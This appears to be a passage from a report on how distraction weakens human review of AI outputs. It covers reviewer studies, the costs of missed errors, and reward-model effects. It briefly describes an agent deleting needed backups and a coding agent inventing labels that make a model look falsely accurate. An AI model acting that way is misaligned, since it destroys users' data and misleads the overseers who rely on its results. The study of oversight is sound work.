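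A second chance to hear or read something can help a lot. In another experiment, Cherry recorded one person reading two passages and mixed them on a single tape, which listeners could replay as often as they liked. They played some phrases 10 or 20 times and eventually separated the passages almost completely. The tape sounded like babble, so they had an obvious reason to replay it. A reviewer who has only half taken in a plausible sentence may think she has understood it and see no reason to reread it. Rereading therefore protects her less against a wrong detail in a smooth sentence than against confusing text.

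**Feedback.** Review is more vulnerable than driving because reviewers get less feedback on their errors. A driver who drifts out of her lane can see it and correct it, whereas a rater who prefers the answer with a false date sees only the next pair of answers. Drivers get no feedback on some lapses, such as missing a billboard. Similarly, people who had missed the clown were generally surprised to learn of him, according to The Psychologist. About half of the drivers studied by Strayer and colleagues said that driving was no harder with a phone, although some had seen other people drive erratically while using one.

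**Automatic skill.** Practice protects some parts of a task from distraction more than others. The drivers with the head-up display kept to their lane but missed brake lights. Cherry's listeners repeated every word correctly but sometimes had little idea what the passage was about, particularly if the subject was difficult. Adults read familiar words with little effort, so a distracted reviewer can get through a page at her usual pace. Comparing each claim with what she knows is far less automatic. Because she reads so easily, she may even fail to notice how little she has checked.

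**Language.** Steering uses sight, space and hand movements, while a phone call uses words, yet the two still interfere. A demanding second task can therefore impair the first even when they use different kinds of information. Listening to a podcast and reading both use language, so a podcast should impair review more than it impairs driving. The overlap matters less if the reviewer is checking the layout of a web page.

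A reviewer knows that she is looking for errors, so she should do better than someone who has no reason to expect what appears, such as a clown. But she doesn't know what an error will look like or where it will be, while a driver watching for a brake light knows its colour and position. Review is therefore more vulnerable to distraction than watching for a known signal, though precise instructions about what to look for should narrow the gap.

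### A podcast during a factual check

Suppose a rater is listening to a podcast while checking an answer about antibiotics. The answer states that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at a hospital in Edinburgh. The year is right, but the hospital was in London. Fleming was Scottish, so Edinburgh sounds plausible.

The podcast may harm review even though the book on tape did no clear harm to simulated driving. The drivers only had to respond to a colour, whereas the rater has to understand a sentence while following another in the same language. Cherry's listeners could follow one message but report almost nothing of the other. The rater will probably alternate instead, listening to the podcast for a few seconds and then returning to the page.

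If she notices that she has lost the thread, she can reread the paragraph and lose mainly time. But the sentence about Edinburgh is easy to follow, so she has no reason to reread it. The podcast should therefore do most harm if she relies on her sense of whether a claim sounds right. It should do less if she looks up every claim, because she can then compare "Edinburgh" with "London" on the screen, though she still has to decide that the location needs checking.

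A podcast may disrupt a reviewer's work even if she tries to ignore it. Roer et al., in *A multilingual preregistered replication of the semantic mismatch effect on serial recall*, found that unexpected words in speech disrupted people who were trying to ignore it while memorising a list, and that the disruption did not fade with repetition. Podcasts contain plenty of unexpected words, so a reviewer who has to keep several facts in mind may be at similar risk, though checking an answer is a different task from memorising a list.

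An experiment on podcasts would need to measure how much raters heard, as Strayer and Johnston did with their quiz. If raters caught just as many errors with a podcast playing but could say little about it afterwards, they might have stopped listening. The result would show that people can sometimes ignore a podcast, not that they can follow one while checking facts.

### An agent's log during a meeting

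Suppose a developer is in a video meeting while an AI agent clears old files from a server. The agent logs each command, and he glances at the log every few minutes. One command deletes a folder of backups that the company still needs.

He is much closer to a driver's position than the rater is. Neither the agent nor the meeting pauses while he finishes a sentence. He can scroll back through the log to see what has happened to the backups, but rereading comes too late to help if nobody can restore them.

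Speaking in the meeting should distract him more than listening, because he has to work out what to say. Listening may distract him too, since colleagues can ask him something at any moment and the log, like the conversation, consists of words. If he glances at the log while composing an answer, he may see the command without registering what it would do. Often he will miss the command simply because he isn't looking at the log when it appears.

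Knowing what to look for would help him. Watching for any command that touches the backups folder is closer to watching for a brake light than watching for "anything odd" is. The name of an important folder might even catch his eye the way a person's own name catches the ear. But no experiment described here tested this, and people have had a lifetime of practice with their own names.

He may also miss parts of the meeting. If someone says his name while he is reading the log, he may not hear it, and even if he does, he may remember little of the question that came before. The Psychonomic Society's *News from the Cocktail Circuit* describes how people easily hear their call sign (a code name used over the radio) but then often follow a different speaker's instruction. He could likewise respond to his name and answer the wrong question.

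The two tasks also differ in how quickly they give feedback. His colleagues will notice within seconds if he fails to answer, but nothing may happen for weeks if he overlooks the deletion. He therefore has an immediate reason to favour the meeting, even though the mistake in the log could do more damage.

### Which findings transfer, and which numbers don't

People can look at something without taking it in, and this is the finding most likely to apply to review. It holds for radiologists searching scans and, less certainly, for drivers passing billboards, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of either task. The ranking of second tasks by how disruptive they are probably applies in part. Composing speech should disrupt a review more than hearing it does. Listening appears harmless during other tasks, but it may not be for a reviewer who is reading.

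People's poor insight into their own lapses should also carry over to review, because a reviewer can't report an error she never noticed, just as a driver can't report a brake light she never noticed. Drivers with the head-up display missed about 17% of the brake lights outright (32 of 192), while only 8% of drivers said they had "rarely" felt aware of them. These figures measure different things, since a driver who misses one light in six can fairly say she is often aware of them.

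The doubling of missed red lights can't be used to estimate how multitasking affects review, because the two tasks can start from very different miss rates. A red flash is easy to detect, so few were missed even without a second task. A second task might double the miss rate of a reviewer who overlooks 3% of obvious typing slips, but it can't double the rate of one who already misses 60% of subtle errors.

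The fall in recognition from 50% to 24% doesn't transfer to review either. It measures memory for billboards that drivers weren't told to study, whereas reading is a reviewer's job. The 29% figure for listeners who heard their own name doesn't estimate the share of serious errors that a distracted reviewer will notice, because most errors contain nothing as familiar to her as her name.

Strayer and Johnston also discuss a study by Redelmeier and Tibshirani of 699 drivers who had been in collisions, which linked phone use to a fourfold increase in the risk of an accident. An upset person may be more likely both to make a call and to drive badly, so the phone may not have caused all of the increase. The figure also describes crashes, which depend partly on speed, traffic and what other drivers do. A missed error in an AI answer doesn't depend on any of these, and it may mislead a user or, in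 a rater's case, become part of a model's training data.

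## Experiments in which people review AI outputs

Several research teams have planted errors in AI outputs, or picked outputs they knew to be wrong, and counted how many errors people caught. Their results are a better guide to how people review AI outputs than studies of missed brake lights or forgotten billboards. To measure the effect of multitasking, though, researchers would also have to compare reviewers with and without a second task.

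### Silent defects in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Most described themselves as intermediate Python programmers. For each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that merges overlapping room bookings. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They had to run a set of automatic checks and could hand in the function only once it passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

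The researchers decided in advance what the agent would deliver. For each participant, two of the six functions were correct, two had a silent defect that passed the checks, and two had an obvious defect that failed them. A comment beside the failed checks explained what was wrong. Participants did one task of each type, saw the results for their three solutions, and then did three more.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They recognised four others but failed to fix them, so they detected 32 (45%) in total. Both figures are hit rates with no matching false-alarm rate, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

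| What the function should do | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Counts each person in one class only | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
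| Queue people on a waiting list | Can overlook a person's earliest request | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Each of these rates is imprecise because there were only about 12 attempts per function. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 35% for the class times and about 47% to 91% for the charges. These intervals don't overlap, so some defects were harder to catch than others. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and a different six might have given 20% or 60%.

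The defect that almost everyone missed is a boundary error, like the refund rule that leaves out day thirty. The agent wrote "less than or equal to" where the requirements called for "less than", so the code goes wrong only when one class ends exactly when the next begins.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in how many they fixed.

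The rate of fixing silent defects also rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants had seen their results between rounds, and one said that a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The first-round rate of 28% may therefore better reflect how people review when they haven't just seen their mistakes. Even that rate could be too high, since study participants may expect to be tested.

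### Which errors people miss

A much larger experiment found a similar spread between easy and hard errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted from the table by an AI. Participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

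Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits, about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category, and only 31% of errors that broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. Another table had a correct figure, but recognizing this required knowing that there are two ways of counting emissions from bought electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The gap between 82% and 31% resembles the one Larigauderie and colleagues found between typing slips and errors of meaning, but Beck's participants had no second task. The experiment had very few tables for each type of error, so part of the gap may be due to the particular tables.

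People can also miss a contradiction within a single short answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 chatbot answers to questions from a critical thinking test. Each answer set out its reasoning step by step and ended with "yes" or "no". In seven of them, the researchers left the reasoning unchanged and planted an error in the conclusion. Participants rejected an estimated 25% to 54% of these seven, depending on the answer's length. No answer was longer than 150 words, so the reasoning was still in view when participants read the conclusion. People would probably miss even more contradictions in a long plan, where the conflicting statements can be pages apart.

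Some of Friedman's participants noticed that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning. One wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". Others trusted the reasoning and accepted the conclusion.

### Checks that could not have found the defect

Most people who missed a silent defect had checked something. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks, using their messages to the agent, the examples they ran and, where necessary, video from their smart glasses. In 65 of the tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks.

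Testing exposes the fault in the function that ignores refunds only if a participant enters a charge and an equal refund, then notices that the total isn't zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task doesn't expose it, and neither does asking the agent to "check the code". A sensible test with a cancelled charge also misses it, because the function gives the right total.

Participants failed to fix 43 defects, 29 of them because they tested nothing specific to the task. In six of those 29 cases they ran only the compulsory checks, and in the other 23 their extra checks were generic. In five more cases, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the remaining four, they saw the problem but didn't fix it.

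This breakdown shows why activity is a poor measure of review. A log would record that a participant ran examples and messaged the agent, but not that the examples were the wrong ones. The second-round improvement also fits this, since participants did extra checking about as often as before (92% and 91% of tasks) but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%.

People who review an agent's research can go wrong in a similar way, by judging whether its method was sensible instead of whether it carried out each step correctly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 technology workers, using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. They had the agent's full record and one of three summaries.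 Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text that included citations, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer required and what the agent had assumed.

Each summary came with different questions, so the checklist may have done best partly because the wrong answers shown with it were easier to catch. Participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable or that they would have done the same. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can go to the right website and still misread the price.

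### Confidence after a missed error

Participants in the coding study rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing their first-round results did not significantly lower their confidence, even though most of them had just submitted a defective function.

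It would be surprising if the gap in confidence were much larger. A reviewer who has found and repaired a defect has good reason to be confident, but a reviewer who has missed one believes she does too, because she doesn't know it is there. A manager who asks reviewers "are you sure?" will therefore learn little about silent defects.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. They averaged 4.14 when people had fixed the defect and 3.49 when they had not. The sixteen people who fixed only one of their two silent defects rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough. In that case, nobody could have used the ratings beforehand to predict a missed defect. The ratings were also no use for comparing people, since those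 who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others.

A better display can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built on the checklist with a display that marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the agent's record. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with a plain version of the record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

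| Outcome | Plain record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Sound answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Seconds taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in this table are calculated from the researchers' published percentages and averages. They show that accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with and without the display.

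Participants caught the wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, which the researchers describe as a medium-sized effect. But with 13 such cases per display, the data are also compatible with no gain in speed. The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is larger, but it is based on 11 cases per display and could be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, the green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account and so also ticked requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

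### Time, pauses and eye movements

Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't by itself show that slower reviewers catch more. Someone who finds a defect in the fourth minute and spends six minutes fixing it would take about as long as someone who needs ten minutes to find it.

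Longer review also doesn't guarantee that people find a defect, because extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to test the right thing. Of the six functions, people spent the least time, 6.1 minutes, on the one that ignored refunds, and they caught that defect most often. They spent 8.7 minutes on the one that handled class times and nearly always missed its defect.

In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were. But when they divided participants into four groups by speed and adjusted for differences such as age and attitude to AI, the slower groups did better, though they also rejected more correct figures.

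Pauses may be a slightly better sign of careful review than activity. In the coding study, participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on the others. They may have been reading and thinking, though some may also have been waiting for the agent to make the correction they had asked for.

Gaze did not reliably indicate how well people reviewed. Overall, participants made 147 fixations per minute when they corrected a silent defect and 167 when they did not. But the 16 people who corrected one silent defect and left the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the one they corrected. The overall difference therefore seems to come from differences between people, not from changes in a person's eye movements when they review well. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish good reviews from poor ones.

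### Does a failure make people check the next output?

Participants in the coding study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure briefly renews people's scrutiny, which fades after a single success.

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained so after the researchers adjusted for how hard each function was. Still, the 11 cases come from only six people. The overall figures also show little sign of a revival. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. (The published numbers don't quite agree, since 40% of 35 is 14, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13.) The half caught directly after a failure is only modestly above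 that 39%, so the more striking result is the low rate after the correct task, 1 of 11. If the true rate were 39% throughout, six people with 11 attempts would do that badly about 3.5% of the time, even if we treat each attempt as independent.

The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those cases came from the second round, after all participants had encountered a visible failure in the first round and seen their results.

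The emissions study tested a related idea with far more people. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how many errors they caught in the seven tables that followed. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the coding result. Nobody told Beck's participants that the early figures were wrong, so the errors could make them more careful only if they noticed them, whereas the coding participants got a failed check and an explanation. Four of the next seven figures were also wrong in both groups, which gave everyone new reasons to be suspicious.

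### Extra work, bonuses and attitudes to AI

In the emissions study, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

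The extra step mainly raised people's criterion for objecting, as distraction did for Ben, probably because objecting now took more work. Code review tools that require a written explanation with every objection may have the same effect.

The chance of a bonus didn't clearly increase the number of errors participants caught. Half of them could win 75 pence, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may have already been trying and missed errors because they didn't understand the definitions.

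People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate. Beck and colleagues had this information for 1,230 participants, who had answered a questionnaire at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. Such sceptics might not be more accurate reviewers if the researchers had planted fewer errors. Suppose sceptics reject ten percentage points more of the wrong figures and ten points more of the correct ones than other people do. They would catch more errors however many there were, but their accuracy would be 1.4 points higher if four figures in seven were wrong and 9.6 points lower if only 2% were.

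### Short and long answers

Friedman's participants were most likely to reject a chatbot's wrong conclusion when its answer was of medium length. The estimated likelihood of rejection was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give people enough reasoning to engage with, without overwhelming them.

Participants rejected 28.5% of the correct short answers and 24.5% of the incorrect ones, so they could not tell which short answers were correct. They could with medium-length answers, rejecting 54% of the incorrect ones and only 19% of the correct ones.

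This is weak evidence that length itself matters. The researchers sorted the chatbot's existing answers into thirds by length, rather than writing each answer at three lengths. Only seven answers were wrong, so each third had two or three of them on average, and one unusually hard question could have produced much of the pattern. The confidence intervals for short and medium answers also overlap (13% to 42%, and 36% to 71%). Settling the question would require giving different people the same wrong conclusion with 50, 100 or 150 words of reasoning.

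### Highlighting some of the errors

In an older experiment, researchers tried to direct reviewers' attention to likely errors. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, describes how his employer, the consulting firm Accenture, and researchers from MIT gave 140 of the firm's research staff text from ChatGPT to turn into two company summaries. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the tool highlighted possibly false statements in orange and text that matched the prompt or other sources in purple. It also listed in blue anything in the prompt that the answer had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw two and a third saw none.

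People who saw highlighting in all three colours found more errors and omissions than those who saw none, but took longer. Two colours gave what the researchers considered the best balance between accuracy and speed. Accenture developed the tool, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* notes, so the firm had an interest in the result.

Orange text shows a distracted reviewer where to look, which should help when she has little attention to spare. But it may also lead her to assume that everything else is sound, and so to miss errors the tool did not highlight. Chakraborty and Stackpole both give a single total for the errors people found, which could rise even if people missed more of the unmarked ones. Suppose a text contains ten errors and the tool marks six. A reviewer who would catch three of those six and two of the other four without highlighting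 might, with it, catch all six but only one of the other four. Her total would rise from five to seven, but she would catch half as many unmarked errors. Researchers could test for this by planting errors that the tool is set to ignore.

The three groups did not differ in how strongly they agreed that they were now more aware of the types of errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors, but that doesn't follow, because participants were rating a change in their awareness, not how many errors they thought they had caught. The highlighting may have helped people find errors in that text without teaching them anything they could use elsewhere.

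### Did any of these experiments divide attention?

None of these experiments compared reviewers who were given a second task with reviewers who were not. The table shows what the researchers varied instead.

| Study | Reviewers | What they reviewed | Errors caught | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | AI-written functions | 39% of silent defects fixed | Whether the code had a defect and whether the checks exposed it |
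| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, study 1 | 12 | An agent's web tasks | Not measured separately | Nothing |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, study 2 | 12 | An agent's answers | 39% to 65% of wrong answers | Type of summary |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, study 3 | 12 | An agent's answers | 54% of wrong answers | Display |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | Figures from tables | 31% to 82%, by type of error | Typing a correction, a bonus, early errors |
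| Friedman and colleagues | 24 | Short reasoned answers | 25% to 54%, by length | Whether the conclusion was right |
| Chakraborty | 140 | Text for company summaries | More with highlighting | Number of highlight colours |

The first of Grunde-McLaughlin's studies comes closest to testing how people detect AI errors while multitasking. Participants ran three web tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task. In six of those 10, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

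The study doesn't show whether multitasking caused those errors, because everyone ran three tasks at once and nobody did a single task for comparison. The agent also made far more mistakes on some tasks than on others. Eight of the 12 participants said they would like to leave the agent running, do something else and come back. One of them had trouble following a run they hadn't checked right away.

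Dissanayake and colleagues heard about the same habit in interviews before their experiment. One person would give an agent a prompt, do something else and return to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. This is mostly task switching, since they turned to something else while there was nothing yet to review. They may behave differently during the review itself, which the interviews barely cover. Accenture's staff had 70 hours to finish their summaries, so many presumably did other work in between, but nobody recorded it.

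Several of these experiments made review harder or gave people reasons to put less effort into it, but that isn't evidence about multitasking. Grunde-McLaughlin's third study had a timer that turned red after five minutes, but a reviewer with a deadline may still give the output her full attention, only for too short a time. Friedman's longer answers gave people more to read and Beck's typing requirement gave them more to do, but neither gave them anything else to attend to. One participant in the coding study reported putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", which could happen even if nothing else was competing for that person's attention.

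These conditions can produce the same missed error, but they need different remedies. A longer deadline helps a hurried reviewer but not one who is listening to a meeting at the same time. The conditions can also occur together, as distraction and haste may have in Büttner's second experiment.

Lu and colleagues' phishing experiments come closer to a direct test, but their participants judged emails rather than AI outputs. The ParallelPilot experiment involved AI-written code but did not include code review.

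The coding study could fairly easily be adapted to test directly how multitasking affects error detection. Researchers could give three groups the same functions with the same silent defects. The first group would review them without distraction. The second would review them while listening to a podcast, then answer questions about it to confirm that they had listened. The third would have no podcast but only as much time as the second group had spent on the code, to separate the effect of distraction from that of haste. Researchers could also measure the false-alarm rate by recording how often people "repaired" functions that were already correct.

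Such a test would need many more people than the original study had. If a podcast lowered the share of silent defects that people fix from 39% to 25%, researchers would need about 170 reviews of defective code in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if every review counted as independent. With two silent defects per person, they would need about 85 people per group, or 255 across three groups.

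## What this predicts for raters and overseers

None of the experiments with AI outputs shows that reviewers miss more errors when they do something else at the same time. The case for expecting it is an argument from research on simpler tasks:

1. Checking whether an output is right takes mental capacity, which people have in limited supply.
2. A second task uses some of that capacity.
3. Reviewers don't slow down enough to make up for the loss.
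4. They therefore miss more errors, and errors of some kinds more than others.

If reviewers did slow down enough, a second task would cost them time but no accuracy, even if the first two premises were true.

### How strong the support is

The evidence that checking meaning takes mental capacity is strong, and comes mainly from Larigauderie's and Mata's experiments with people under mental load. Both used simpler material than a code change or a nine-page plan, so checking either of those should take at least as much capacity.

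How much attention a second task takes from reviewing depends on the task. The evidence that it takes attention is strong for composing speech or making a stream of decisions, moderate for following a podcast, and weak for quiet music without words. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which cognitive load made people more likely to accept a machine's wrong advice. People with only one task also accepted wrong advice, so removing the second task would not make reviewers reliable.

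The claim that reviewers fail to compensate for multitasking has the weakest support. Some of Büttner's participants slowed down under load and accepted no more flawed statements than they did without it, but others hurried and accepted more. Interruptions clearly slowed radiologists, but it is unclear whether they reduced accuracy. Drivers on the phone left more room ahead of them, though not enough to make up for the distraction. How well a reviewer compensates probably depends on her pay and deadlines.

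There is moderate evidence that distraction affects some errors more than others. Readers under mental load still catch typos but miss errors of meaning, and people tend to overlook things that are rare or that they aren't looking for. But distraction can't cause many more misses of an error that nearly everyone already overlooks, such as the boundary error in the class-times function. Most of the extra misses should therefore be errors of medium difficulty, which an attentive reviewer usually catches but only by stopping to think.

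### Would experts, slower work or more reviewers prevent this?

Experts need less effort to check familiar material, and distraction did not stop people from rejecting false statements on subjects they knew well. Expertise should therefore reduce the effect of distraction, but only if the expert checks the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left. Unless someone intervened, the agent would invent a "left the company" label from the same variables it then used to predict it, producing a model that looked highly accurate but did not predict real departures. Eleven of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model submitted work with this fault.

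When the researchers asked participants about what they had built, people with data-science expertise scored 51% on average and the others 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed everything to several sub-agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. The groups were very small and nobody had a second task, but a distracted expert could easily end up in the same position.

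Reviewers can set their own pace, which is the strongest objection to this prediction, but slowing down may make them look unproductive. The seven participants who best understood their work had completed an average of 30% of the task's requirements, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it less well. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. His article is an opinion piece without figures, but it describes the conditions in which reviewers are least likely to slow down.

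People may miss serious errors while multitasking, even if they try to multitask only when little is at stake. Some of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment reported checking important outputs more carefully, but one said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." People also can't always tell how much is at stake without reading the output. A command that deletes a temporary file may look much like one that deletes a customer database. A rater's single comparison matters very little, but a company may use thousands like it to train a model that answers millions of questions.

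Extra reviewers help less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose reviewers work independently and each misses 40% of errors. If all errors are equally hard, two reviewers will both miss 16% of them, and five will all miss 1%. If instead half the errors are easy, with each reviewer missing 10% of those, and half are hard, with each missing 70%, one reviewer still misses 40% overall, but two both miss 25% and five all miss about 8%. Nearly all the errors that all five miss are hard ones. If distraction mainly makes the same subtle errors harder for everyone to catch, adding distracted reviewers is a poor substitute for removing the distraction.

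### How missed errors reverse a preference

A rater's mistakes matter through the pattern they leave in many comparisons. In an invented example, raters compare two answers, one sound and one with a hidden factual error. A rater spots the error with probability p and then always prefers the sound answer. A rater who misses it prefers the sound answer only 40% of the time, because the flawed one reads better. The sound answer therefore wins with probability

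P = p + 0.4(1 − p)

Developers often train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the share of wins into a difference in reward between the two answers:

difference = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The table gives the difference a reward model would learn from many such comparisons. Its last column shows the result if the developer asked three independent raters about each pair and took the majority view.

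| Chance of spotting the error (p) | Sound answer wins | Difference in reward | Sound answer wins a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88% | 1.99 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.85 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 46% | −0.16 | 44% |

When p, the chance that a rater notices the error, falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the sound answer's reward advantage over the flawed one falls by more than half, although the reward model still ranks the sound answer first. When p is below 1/6, most raters prefer the flawed answer, and training favors better prose even when it comes with an error. Adding raters and taking a majority vote then makes the result worse, because the flawed answer becomes more likely to win.

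The reversal depends on the flawed answer's advantage in style. If raters who miss the error prefer the sound answer with probability q, the preference reverses when

p < (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

The threshold rises from 1/6 to 3/8 when q is 0.2. If q is 0.5, inattentive raters only add noise, and no amount of inattention reverses the preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. This supports a q below 0.5 but doesn't establish how far below.

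Distraction should therefore impair error detection most when the error is subtle and the answer is well written. A model trained on distracted raters' comparisons could learn to avoid obvious mistakes while still making plausible ones, and its developer might take the disappearance of obvious mistakes as a sign that the ratings were good.

### Inattentive raters and reward models

Real preference data are noisy, but it is hard to say how much of the noise comes from inattention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports noise above 20% in many datasets and notes that these data have no true labels to check raters against. Two attentive raters may disagree because they want different things from an answer.

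*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing the scores the same person gave when rating nearly the same material more than once. In two public datasets that used a 100-point scale, these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

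In 44 cases where a rater scored identical material inconsistently, the researchers judged the probable cause from the content. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion and only four to a failure of the rating process, such as not reading carefully. But a rater who was watching television could also have scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, so the content can't rule out distraction. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. But those checks identify people who aren't reading at all, and someone half-listening to a podcast might well pass them.

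In the dataset about harmful requests, the less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may be a ceiling effect, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, though removing raters at random would change some close verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

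In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how faulty labels affect reward models by swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward difference between the two answers for a small model, and swapping about 33% did so for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, which a developer could easily overlook. Accuracy can change little while the reward difference shrinks because, as in the worked example, the reward for the sound answer can fall a long way before the ranking changes.

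Wu also varied which pairs had their labels swapped. Swapping the 30% with the clearest difference left the signal largely intact, but swapping the 30% that were closest nearly destroyed it. Distracted raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so their errors may do similar damage. In another test, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the scores the model gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

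A computer made all of these swaps, so the experiment shows the effect of bad labels but not how many distracted people produce. Randomly swapping half of the labels, the worst random case, only removes the preference, whereas raters who consistently favour the better-written wrong answer could reverse it.

### What overseers let through and forget

An overseer's mistake takes effect because no other reviewers' votes offset it. A missed flaw may be harmless, or it may cause the only backup to be deleted, so the overseer's employer needs to know which errors she misses as well as how many.

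A reviewer who is multitasking may also forget what she approved, because divided attention weakens memory even for things people judged correctly at the time. She may then not notice when a later change conflicts with an earlier one.

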